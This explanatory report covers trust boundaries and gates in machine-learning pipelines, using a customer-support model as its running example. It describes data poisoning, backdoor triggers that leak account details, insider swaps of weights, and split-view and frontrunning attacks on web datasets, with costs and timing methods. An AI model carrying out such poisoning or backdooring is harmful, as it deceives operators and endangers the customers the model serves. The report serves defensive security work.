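# Trust boundaries in machine-learning pipelines: which checks belong between data collection, training and serving

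## The pipeline, its artefacts and what a trust boundary is

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns data into a trained model and puts it into use. Each step reads files, changes them or makes new ones, and passes them to the next step. Operators rarely make all these files themselves. They copy web pages, download datasets that other people assembled, install software libraries, and often begin from a model that another company trained. A trust boundary is a point where data, code or a model passes between parties or components that the operator trusts to different degrees. A gate is an enforced check at such a point.

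Suppose a company wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. Training one from scratch would cost too much, so the company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller body of text suited to the job, in this case documents scraped from the web and transcripts of old customer-support conversations. It serves the result through an API, an interface that lets other programs send questions and get answers.

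This division of labour is normal. In generative AI, different organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application development, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing pre-trained models, hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

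### From raw data to logs

| Stage | What the company does | Artefact it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scrapes documents, exports transcripts, downloads the open-weight model | Raw text files and the downloaded model files |
| Storage | Keeps the raw files where later steps can read them | A stored dataset with a version number |
| Preparation | Removes duplicates and personal details, turns the text into training examples | The training set, plus a separate test set |
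| Training | Runs the fine-tuning code on the training set | Checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights |
| Evaluation | Puts test questions to a checkpoint and scores the answers | An evaluation report |
| Registry | Records the chosen checkpoint as a version and marks whether staff have approved it | An approved model version |
| Serving | Loads the approved version and answers requests | Responses to customers |
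| Logging | Records requests, responses and customers' ratings | Logs, some of which become new training data |

An artefact is any stored object that the pipeline produces or consumes. Artefacts include datasets, checkpoints and evaluation reports, as well as the training code, configuration files and libraries, which are used at nearly every stage.

Publications divide the pipeline differently. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, uses six stages, from planning to monitoring. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) separates steps within training, including batching (grouping the examples), gradient computation (working out how each weight should change) and checkpointing. More importantly, it says that current pipelines have no principled way to determine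 what happens to a single data point on its way through. Once training has mixed the transcripts into the weights, the company cannot open a checkpoint and identify the numbers that came from one conversation, so any checks on individual transcripts have to happen before training.

Some artefacts change after they are published or evaluated. A published dataset is often a list of labels and links to other people's servers, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so its content can change after publication and no single party controls all of it. The model that serves customers may also differ from the one the company evaluated, because operators often quantise a model before serving it, meaning that they store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which attackers could exploit common quantisation methods to produce a harmful model from a full-precision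 version that appeared benign. Even an accurate evaluation report on the full-precision checkpoint would not cover the quantised model that customers use.

The pipeline is also a loop. If the company trains its next version on logged conversations, anything a customer types into the chat window may become training data. The NSA asks operators to handle user feedback to the same security standards as training data, and to repeat verification and validation whenever they introduce new data or feedback into the model.

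### Boundaries and gates

The term "trust boundary" comes from threat modelling, which examines a system's design for ways an attacker could abuse it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical division between areas with different levels of trust. Its examples, all from ordinary software, are the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between processes on one machine, and between the memory of a user's program and that of the operating system. Calls that cross a boundary often need authentication (establishing who is calling) and authorisation (establishing what that caller may do). The receiving side may also have to treat incoming data as untrusted and validate or block it. Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a training page, adds connections to third-party services and parts of a system that only administrators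 can reach, and warns that attackers target such places most.

Practitioners define the term in different ways. *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, a post on a threat-modelling forum, quotes a survey in which 64% of people defined it as "a grouping of things that share the same level of trust". That definition refers to an area, whereas the one used for placing checks refers to the crossing between areas. Both fit the same diagram, but the crossing is more useful to name because a check happens when something passes from one area to another.

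Some crossings in the example are easy to see, such as when a scraped page moves from the public web into the company's storage, or when the open-weight model moves from a stranger's account on a sharing site to a training machine. Others happen entirely inside the company. Suppose a dozen researchers can write files on the training cluster, but only the serving machines and two release engineers can use the registry. A checkpoint that moves from the cluster to the registry then crosses a trust boundary. Such a move into a more trusted environment is called promotion.

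A gate admits, holds or rejects an artefact at a trust boundary. For example, a program can act as a gate by adding a checkpoint to the registry only if a passing evaluation report accompanies it. A warning that an engineer can dismiss is not a gate, because nothing enforces it. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) calls for promotion gates that require "attack-aware validation" before deployment, which means the operator tests whether the model withstands deliberate attack as well as running the usual accuracy tests.

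A trust boundary exists whether or not anyone checks what crosses it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies five trust boundaries in a language-model service. One separates the provider from its upstream suppliers of text, checkpoints and software libraries, and the provider can add checks there. Another separates the developer's instructions, the user's message and any outside documents within the text that the model receives with each request. Current models have no point at which to enforce this second boundary, because all the text arrives as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

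### Why a file without code can still be an attack

Ordinary software security already covers one danger in model files. Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file, and in some formats, such as pickle, a common format for Python objects, this can run code. If the company loads a malicious pickle file, commands inside it can run on the training machine before the model has processed any text. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) cites a large-scale analysis of publicly shared models which found that unsafe formats remain common. Safer formats and careful loading deal with much of this danger.

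A support transcript used as training data is plain text. It executes nothing, so a malware scanner will rightly find no malware in it. But models learn their decision logic from data, so according to the NSA, an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* explains that traditional software processes data transiently, whereas a machine-learning system encodes patterns from its data into parameters that persist. Unlike a false address in a customer record, which may spoil one delivery, a false answer in the training set can shape the replies that many later customers get.

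Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, someone might edit public web pages that the company is going to scrape, so that the model later recommends a dangerous way to reset a device. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The support model might follow the company's rules in every conversation except those in which the customer mentions a "blue folder", and then give out account details without asking for proof of identity. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because test questions are unlikely to include that phrase. *Security & Privacy* describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which an image classifier for vehicles keeps its normal accuracy on clean images but fails to detect pedestrians who wear certain patterns.

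Reading the downloaded weights may not reveal such behaviour. In source code, a reviewer can in principle find the line that tests for "blue folder" and ask why it is there, but weights are numbers that jointly produce every response. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit them in the way that they can often audit open-source software. They also mention a theoretical construction by Goldwasser and colleagues for planting backdoors that are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense, though they note that its practicality is an open question. They report experiments showing that backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so the company cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove them. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating models as untrusted system components and designing the application so that a bad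 output can do only limited harm.

Knowing who supplied the data does not guarantee that the data is correct. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's engineers to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised. In their example, a company scrapes oil futures prices from a well-known and trusted website, and attackers later break into the site and change the data. The company still connects to the right site, so a check on the site's identity would pass even though the prices are false.

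### Same bytes, who vouches, fit for use

A check on an artefact can establish whether its bytes have changed, who vouches for it, or whether it is fit for the company's intended use. A gate that establishes one of these does not establish the other two, and much confusion about "verified" models and datasets comes from failing to distinguish them.

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the digest. In Dhekne's notation, the producer of an artefact *A* records *d* = *H*(*A*), where *H* is the hash function. Whoever later receives a candidate file *A′* computes *d′* = *H*(*A′*), and if *d′* differs from *d*, the file has changed. For instance, the company can record the digest of its training set when preparation ends and recompute it just before training starts to detect any edit in between.

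The check takes little time. Dhekne's library, which uses the hash function SHA-256 and also compares software versions, took a median of 3.3 seconds to verify a one-gibibyte file. At that rate, a 14-gigabyte file, roughly the size of a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, would take less than a minute.

A digest match covers only the model file, so the libraries that load it may still have changed. The match is also only as reliable as the recorded digest, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the digest stored beside it can make them match.

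A signature is a value made with a private key that lets anyone who holds the matching public key check who vouched for a digest. If the developer of the open-weight model signs its digest, an attacker who swaps the model file on the download site cannot produce a valid signature for the new file without the developer's private key. Google (2025) says its model-signing library is meant to let users verify that the model in their application is exactly the one its developers created. To check the signature, the company must already know which public key belongs to the developer.

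The company ultimately cares about whether an artefact is **fit for use**, which no formula can determine. Someone has to examine the content, test the model, and judge the result against a purpose. Angry and abusive messages may be excellent for training a filter but unsuitable for training a support agent. This judgement can also be more or less certain, whereas a digest either matches or does not.

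Suppose an outside contractor runs the company's help desk and supplies 50,000 transcripts. An attacker bribes one of the contractor's employees, who adds 200 invented conversations. In each, the customer mentions a blue folder and the agent gives out account details without an identity check. The contractor, unaware of this, computes the digest of the finished file and signs it. The company downloads the file, recomputes the digest and checks the signature. The digest matches and the signature is valid, because the file is exactly what the contractor sent and the contractor did vouch for it. The dataset is still poisoned, and training on it may give the model a backdoor.

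Finding the invented conversations is much harder than checking the signature. They make up 0.4% of the file, so a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none (0.996^100 ≈ 0.67). A reviewer who does see one may take it for the work of a careless agent. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in large training corpora.

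Tools and guidance on integrity often state this limit explicitly. Dhekne states that an artefact already malicious when the library first records it can still pass every later verification. The NSA quotes a similar caveat that signed records of a media file's origin help users judge authenticity but do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

A valid signature is still useful after the company discovers the poisoning, because it shows which supplier's file to investigate. Signing also makes the order of checks important. The NSA advises operators to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious material before ingesting it, and to sign it at ingestion. If the company signs the transcripts without inspecting them, its signature will cover the 200 invented conversations too, and staff at later stages will have more reason to trust the file.

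## How to draw the boundaries and place the gates

Engineers find the trust boundaries in a pipeline by drawing everything that flows through it and marking where control changes hands. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a blog post about a small system its author built, for example, begins with a high-level diagram of the whole system. The method has five steps.

1. Draw the stores, the processes and the flows between them. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, a report from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, give a generic diagram with nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs, which can serve as a checklist. Libraries, configuration files and test questions belong in the drawing too, because each can change the finished model or the decision to release it.
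2. Beside each store and process, write down everyone who can change it, including administrators, contractors and cloud providers. Marshall and colleagues count training data stores, and the systems that host them, as part of what a threat model has to cover.
3. Mark every flow where control changes, which means that someone who can change the source has no permission to change the destination.
4. For each marked flow, list what an attacker on the less trusted side could change. Besides the content, this may include the amount of data, its timing, its file format or its version. McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control.
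5. Choose a check, and decide what happens to an artefact that fails it. The gate might reject the artefact, or quarantine it, which means holding it apart until someone supplies missing evidence or makes a decision. A gate fails closed if it also refuses passage when evidence is missing or unclear.

For the third step, let *W*(*A*) be the set of people and programs that can change what store *A* holds. A flow from *A* to *B* crosses a trust boundary if *W*(*A*) has a member that is not in *W*(*B*), because the flow lets that member affect *B* without permission to write there. Moving a checkpoint from the training cluster to the registry is one such flow, because the researchers can write only to the cluster. Gates depend on access control, because researchers who could also write to the registry could bypass any gate between the two.

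For secrets, the comparison is of read access instead of write access. A flow needs a check if some people who can read the destination are not allowed to read the source. The model's answers need a check because they might repeat a customer's address from an old transcript.

### Where on the flow to check

A check belongs before the first step that lets the input affect the system or that is hard to undo. If the input could have changed since that check, the company should check it again just before using it. The steps that need a check first are usually parsing a file, writing it to a trusted store, starting a training run, promoting a checkpoint and loading a model. A malformed file can exploit a flaw in the program that parses it, and later jobs tend to use whatever they find in a trusted store.

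Training is especially hard to undo. McGraw and colleagues point out that removing data from a trained model means retraining it from scratch on the remaining data, which is expensive and often infeasible. Before training, the company can just delete a bad transcript.

Inspecting a document carries some risk because a program has to parse it. The company can deal with this in two steps. First, a simple program checks the file's size, type, digest and signature without interpreting the content. A second program then parses the file on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and cannot write to the trusted store. A separate job copies only the files that pass into the store.

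The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) describes hypothetical attacks at each stage of a pipeline, which are useful for testing this rule. In one, a malicious insider replaces the pre-trained weights with a subtly modified version just before a scheduled retraining run. A company that checked the weights only when it downloaded them would train on the altered file. A second check immediately before the run would catch the swap, provided the insider could not also change the recorded digest.

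In another of OpenSSF's examples, the attacker edits a configuration file instead of the data. The edit changes a training mix drawn equally from different sources to a 70/30 split in favour of the less carefully curated ones. Every document has already passed inspection, so further checks on documents may find nothing. The placement rule still works, but only if the diagram shows the configuration file as a separate input. Test questions are also easy to leave out of the diagram. OpenSSF describes an attacker who poisons the test data so that an inaccurate model passes. Although test questions never affect the weights, they affect which model the company promotes, so the company should check them before evaluation starts.

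The rule works less well against an attack spread over many batches. OpenSSF describes samples that seem legitimate and pass security assessments but skew the model further with each retraining cycle. A check before each training run is in the right place to catch this attack, but each batch may still pass on its own.

### The support model's boundaries

Suppose the company in the running example also rents its training machines from a cloud provider and retrains the model every month on recent conversations. Its diagram would contain at least these boundaries.

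| What crosses, and who controls each side | What an attacker could do | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped pages: anyone who can edit the sites → the data team | Plant false advice, or send a file that exploits the parser | Parse on an isolated machine and inspect the content before copying to the trusted store | Drop the page |
| Transcripts: the contractor and its staff → the data team | Add invented conversations | Check digest and signature on arrival, then inspect the content | Quarantine the batch and ask the contractor |
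| Open-weight model: its developer and the download site → the training team | Hide code in the file or a backdoor in the weights | Check digest, signature and file format before opening, then test behaviour | Reject the file |
| Libraries: outside maintainers → the training team | Publish a malicious package under a familiar name | Accept only listed versions whose digests match | Stop the installation |
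| Transcripts and weights: the company → the cloud provider's machines, and back | Read the transcripts or alter the weights | Obtain signed evidence about the machine's state, if the provider offers it | Send nothing |
| Training set, configuration and starting weights: everyone who can edit them → the training run | Change a file after its inspection | Recompute all digests just before the run | Do not start the run |
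| Test questions: the staff who write them → the release engineers | Make a bad model pass | Restrict who can edit them, and check the digest before evaluation | Discard the evaluation report |
| Checkpoint: researchers → the release engineers | Submit a different checkpoint from the one evaluated | Match the checkpoint's digest to the one in the report | Leave it out of the registry |
| Approved model: anyone who can alter the file on its way → the serving machines | Swap the weights, restore an old version or change settings | Check digest, version and settings when loading | Keep serving the last approved version |
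| Customers' messages: customers → the serving machines | Override instructions or extract private data | Validate the request and limit what the model can do and reveal | Refuse the request |
| Logged conversations: customers → the data team | Plant conversations or false ratings | Inspect them as outside data and cap each customer's share | Quarantine the batch |

The company can drop a suspicious web page because it has many others and nobody to ask about that one. Transcripts are scarcer, and the contractor can explain an odd batch, so quarantining the batch makes more sense than dropping it.

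If a new model fails the check at serving, the serving machine can reject it and keep using the last approved one, so customers still get answers. But an attacker who can make the check fail repeatedly could then keep the company on an old model with a known weakness. A failed load should therefore alert a person as well as trigger the fallback. OpenSSF also recommends version control to prevent an update from installing an old, potentially vulnerable model. A digest check alone would not prevent this if staff had once approved that version.

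No single check secures the boundary at the chat window, because current models cannot reliably separate the customer's text from the developer's instructions. For interfaces to models trained on sensitive data, Marshall and colleagues suggest rejecting any request that does not meet the definition of a valid input and returning only the information needed. A persuasive request for someone else's account details could still be valid in form, so the company also needs ordinary software to decide which accounts the model can look up in each conversation.

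### From the logs back to the training set

Chat logs cross a trust boundary on their way into the training set, just as scraped pages do, because customers write much of their content but have no permission to write to the training set. Staff may still think of the logs as internal data because they are stored on the company's own machines.

McGraw and colleagues mention a well-known failure of this kind, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from raw Twitter content. Microsoft withdrew it after it produced racist and sexist messages. McGraw and colleagues consider systems that keep learning during use more exposed than those trained once and frozen. The company in the example retrains monthly from stored logs, which gives it some of the protection of a frozen model because staff have time to inspect each batch before the model learns from it.

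Limiting how much each customer can contribute reduces the damage from planted conversations. Without a limit, an attacker who opened 20 accounts and held 25 conversations a day on each for 30 days would get 15,000 planted conversations into the next training batch. If the company used at most five conversations per account each month, only 100 would get in. The attacker could respond by opening more accounts, so the limit works best if accounts cost money or require proof of identity.

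The gradual attack needs a different defence. Suppose the company compares each month's logs with the previous month's and raises an alert if the share of conversations without an identity check rises by at least two percentage points. An attacker who raises the share by one point a month will never trigger the alert, and after a year the share will be 12 points higher. If the company instead compared each month's logs with a fixed reference set of conversations that staff had reviewed carefully, the alert would come in the second month. Legitimate changes, such as customers asking about a new product, could also trigger it, so someone has to investigate the cause and decide whether to update the reference set.

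The logs also contain the model's own replies. If the company trains on these replies without correcting them, a mistake in one version can become a training example for the next. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google Translate once trained on pages it had translated. They warn that an operator can create such a loop without knowing it if the system's output is public and its training data come from public sources. This could happen to the company if customers post the model's answers on a forum that the company scrapes. The company could find some of these posts by searching the scraped text for passages that match replies in its logs.

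### How published schemes draw the lines

McGraw and colleagues attach 78 risks to the nine components of their diagram. OpenSSF divides the work into nine lifecycle stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists threats, controls and responsible staff for each. A list organised by stage is easy to put into practice because each team can see what it has to do.

However, McGraw and colleagues warn that the logical divisions of a pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that engineers must create trust boundaries as "an explicit and separate exercise". They add that many container systems for machine learning put everything into one large container (a package that holds a program and the software it needs) with no boundaries inside it. A diagram might show preparation and training as separate boxes even though one account runs both, so an attacker who takes over the account controls both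 stages. Elsewhere in the same report, McGraw and colleagues call components "natural trust boundaries" where engineers can place controls. The two statements are compatible only if engineers first give each component its own limited access.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* criticises the Berryville list because its risks overlap, making it unclear, for example, which problems belong under data confidentiality and which under data storage. The post suggests that the list would have had less overlap but more repetition if McGraw and colleagues had also analysed data flows, and concludes that their work is more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one. Some repetition is worth accepting when placing gates, because a list of flows includes the open-weight model each time it moves, and someone could replace it during any of those moves.

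Khalifa University's *STRIDE AI*, a set of slides on threat modelling, instead begins with the assets a team wants to protect, such as training data and model parameters, and then considers how each could fail. This is a good way to notice something missing from the diagram, but a list of assets does not by itself show where control changes. The Berryville Institute's follow-up, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), adapts the original 78 risks to language models.

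Zhou and colleagues draw their five boundaries between parties that distrust one another. Two of these are easy to miss in a lifecycle diagram. One lies between customers who share a serving system, where one customer's requests can affect another's response times and so reveal something about those requests. The other lies between a customer and the provider of a model, who could run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Zhou and colleagues reviewed cryptographic and hardware protections against the provider, but customers could adopt none of them on their own. Similarly, the company can mark the boundary with its rented training machines on its diagram, but it needs the cloud provider's cooperation to check what happens there.

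Zhou and colleagues place no trust boundary inside the provider's organisation. A researcher there could replace a checkpoint on its way to the registry without crossing any of their five boundaries. OpenSSF, by contrast, includes insider attacks at several stages. For a company with two employees who both have access to everything, Zhou and colleagues' simpler scheme may be adequate. In the running example, it would leave out the boundary between the researchers and the release engineers.

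Marshall and colleagues assume that every data provider is compromised. OpenSSF instead recommends assigning trust levels to collections of data, keeping separate access controls for each level, and requiring further approval for data from the lower ones. If the company treated every source as compromised, it would have no basis for deciding where its few reviewers should spend their time. With trust levels, though, it might accept data without inspection from a reputable source that attackers had taken over. A reasonable compromise is for staff to inspect all data and let the trust level determine how closely they do so.

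### One strong outer check or several inside

OpenSSF's diagram shows a secure environment as a dashed line around the whole pipeline, with further controls at each stage. A company with few security staff might wonder whether the outer boundary would be enough, since a single entrance is simpler to build and maintain. McGraw and colleagues list simplicity among their security principles because complex systems are more likely to contain mistakes.

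An outer check is not enough, though. The insiders in OpenSSF's examples are already past it, and customers' conversations enter the logs through the company's own service. Nobody can test a checkpoint at the entrance because training has not produced it yet.

Repeated checks can catch what one check misses, but only if they fail in different ways. Suppose two inspections each miss 20% of poisoned files. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. If both use the same filter, any file that gets past the first will also get past the second. McGraw and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how a filter works may be able to use that knowledge to craft malicious input.

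Each added gate also stops some clean data. If five gates each wrongly hold 2% of clean batches independently, about 10% of clean batches will be held at least once (1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096). McGraw and colleagues caution that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. An engineer who has released dozens of clean batches from quarantine may release the next batch without looking.

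Digest checks are fast and almost never fail on an unchanged file, so the company can repeat them at every crossing. Content inspection is slow, and it can miss harmful data or flag harmless data. It therefore makes sense to inspect content thoroughly before training, then use digests to show that later steps are using the same files. The company should inspect the content again if a processing step alters it or if staff learn of an attack that the first inspection did not look for.

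According to OpenSSF, a model that is part of a larger product may not need a separate check, because verifying that the product is authentic may verify the model as well. If the model arrives on its own, for example in an update, the company has to verify it separately.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning and model poisoning. In the Act, "model poisoning" means attacks that manipulate pre-trained components used in training, such as the downloaded open-weight model in the running example.

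The article also covers the return path from serving to training, though for a different reason. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A company that retrains monthly on its own model's replies would be unwise to assume this rule does not apply to it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties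 start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A model that only answers support questions probably falls outside both groups, but if the company also used it to assess customers' credit, Article 15 would likely apply.

Article 15 does not specify where in a pipeline the checks belong or how much testing is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and discuss the difficulty of applying them, to inform future technical standards. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but that paragraph names accuracy and robustness and does not mention cybersecurity, which includes the duty to address poisoning. A company that must comply could use its boundary table to explain which measures it considered appropriate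 and why it placed each one where it did.

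## Checking where data came from and that it has not changed

Before judging whether a scraped page or a support transcript is good training data, the company can check that it came from the expected source and has not changed since someone last examined it. Both checks have often been difficult for large web datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can exploit this by taking over a web address that a dataset already lists, or by editing a public page just before someone copies it.

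### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets contain only links and captions, so users download the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, and the images would take up several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy concerns also discourage maintainers from distributing copies.

Owners lease their domain names, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because a dataset's maintainer and a later user get different content from the same address.

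In May and August 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Expired domains hosted between 0.29% of a dataset's images (in LAION-2B-en) and 6.48% (in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010). By buying the expired domains with the most images per dollar, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images.

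The attack can work with far fewer poisoned examples. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and leaving the captions unchanged. The model assigned a chosen image to the attacker's category in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 images, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These figures are for image models, so they do not show how many poisoned pages the company's support model could tolerate.

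People were still downloading these datasets from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests and returned an error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

A new dataset is not necessarily safer than an old one. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of the domains hosting its images expired during that time. When it was released in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought enough of those domains to control 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The company has the same problem if it scrapes from a list of approved help sites that an employee compiled two years ago.

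### Edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker who cannot buy a site may still be able to edit it. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but most people who train models on Wikipedia use its published snapshots, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for timing a malicious edit so that a snapshot captures it.

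At the time of their study, the English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel for nearly a day, each reading its share of the articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady rate. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would read a particular article:

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*′₀)

Here *t*₀ is the start of the current snapshot, *t*′₀ is the start of the previous one, and *t*′ is when the program read the article in the previous snapshot. If the program reached the article five hours after the start of the previous snapshot, it would probably reach it five hours after the start of the current one. Most of these estimates were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

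The attacker has to edit early enough to get into the snapshot but too late for editors to revert the change first. Carlini and colleagues combined the errors in their predictions of snapshot times with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reverted changes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect account blocks and edit limits to keep a real attacker below these figures, though an attacker who wants to plant one false answer needs only one article.

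Wikipedia could make the attack harder by reading articles in random order. Vandalism took 2.5 hours to detect on average, so if the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot for about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could instead delay each snapshot's release and apply corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both defences work less well for articles that few people watch, and neither stops a subtle edit that moderators consider legitimate.

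Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since marked its old snapshots as deprecated and introduced a new export system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a page on the project's task tracker, gives guaranteed service levels as the reason for the change, not poisoning. Exports still follow the calendar, with a mid-month run for 15 October 2025 and another export dated 1 January 2026. An attacker must also predict when the system reads each article, and it is unclear whether the new system makes that harder.

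The company could protect itself without waiting for Wikimedia by comparing two successive snapshots and using only the passages that appear in both. An edit reverted between the two would then be left out. If an attacker had a 6.5% chance of getting into each snapshot, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of getting into both would be about 0.4%. The real chance is probably higher, because an attacker would choose a neglected article where a false edit might survive for months. The comparison would also delay new material from reaching the training set by one snapshot.

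### Recording digests and rejecting mismatches

Digests can prevent split-view poisoning if the maintainer records one for each file when first collecting it and publishes it in the index beside the file's address. Users then recompute the digest of each file they download and reject any file that does not match. Someone who buys the domain can serve a different file but cannot make it match the published digest.

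Many harmless files fail this check too. A site owner who resizes an image or saves it in another format changes its bytes, and therefore its digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset released in 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original digests. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

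Suppose the company downloads 10,000 product guides from an index with digests and finds roughly the same proportions. An attacker has bought one expired domain and replaced 20 of the guides.

| What happened to the guide | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 1,200 | Nothing to check |
| Unchanged | 3,300 | Admit |
| Changed harmlessly | 5,480 | Reject |
| Replaced by the attacker | 20 | Reject |

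The check rejects all 20 poisoned guides, but it also rejects 274 harmless ones for every poisoned one. At two minutes per guide, reading all 5,500 rejected guides would take a reviewer more than 180 hours. The company should either discard them or treat them as new data, which means inspecting the content from scratch and recording a new digest.

These proportions come from images after a five-year gap. Web pages may fail the check more often, because many contain advertisements or dates that change between visits. For these pages, the company could compute the digest from the extracted text instead of the whole page, as long as it uses the same version of the extraction program each time.

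A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would reject fewer harmless files. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so this check would not reliably stop the attack. If the company does its own scraping and may lawfully keep the files, a better option is to store each page when it first inspects it and train on the stored copy. It then doesn't need to download the page again, and any digest mismatch in the store is a real cause for alarm.

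A maintainer who kept no copies of the original files cannot safely compute digests from a fresh download years later, because an attacker may already have replaced some of the files.

### How dataset maintainers responded

Before this research, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the oldest of the ten datasets, came with cryptographic digests, and few people used them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one script per dataset could verify the digests. By the time they revised their paper, six more datasets had added digests of their images: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions. COYO-700M and VGG Face had no digests, nor did three large datasets released after the research became public (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC).

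Carlini and colleagues also added digest checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, so publishing digests does not keep out altered images unless users turn it on. The program can also resize images as it downloads them, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page. It has to check the digest before resizing, because even an untouched image would fail afterwards.

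The NSA's 2025 guidance on AI data recommends the same defence, in which curators attach digests to all the raw data they reference and users discard any data that fails the check. It also recommends that curators periodically download their own data again and remove or flag anything that has changed. This would help users who never check digests, but only after the curator notices the change.

None of this works for a general web crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare the data with. The NSA suggests accepting a crawled item only if it appears on many different websites. The company would need to count independent owners instead of addresses, because an attacker who bought 30 cheap domains could post the same false answer on all of them. The NSA advises organisations that cannot afford careful checking not to use web-crawled data for now.

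A reviewer and a model can read different text from the same file, even when a matching digest shows that the file has not changed. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDF files whose on-screen text differs from the text a program extracts, and finds many PDF parsers and language-model services vulnerable. If a supplier sends such a file, the reviewer may approve a harmless manual while the pipeline trains on hidden instructions. Reviewers should therefore read the extracted text that the model will learn from.

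### Signed versions and source labels

After data enters the store, staff and programs keep changing it. They remove duplicates, delete personal details and correct errors, so the digest of the original file no longer matches the training set. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later revision sign that revision. It also recommends an append-only record of changes, in which people can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones. (A later section explains how signatures and such records work.)

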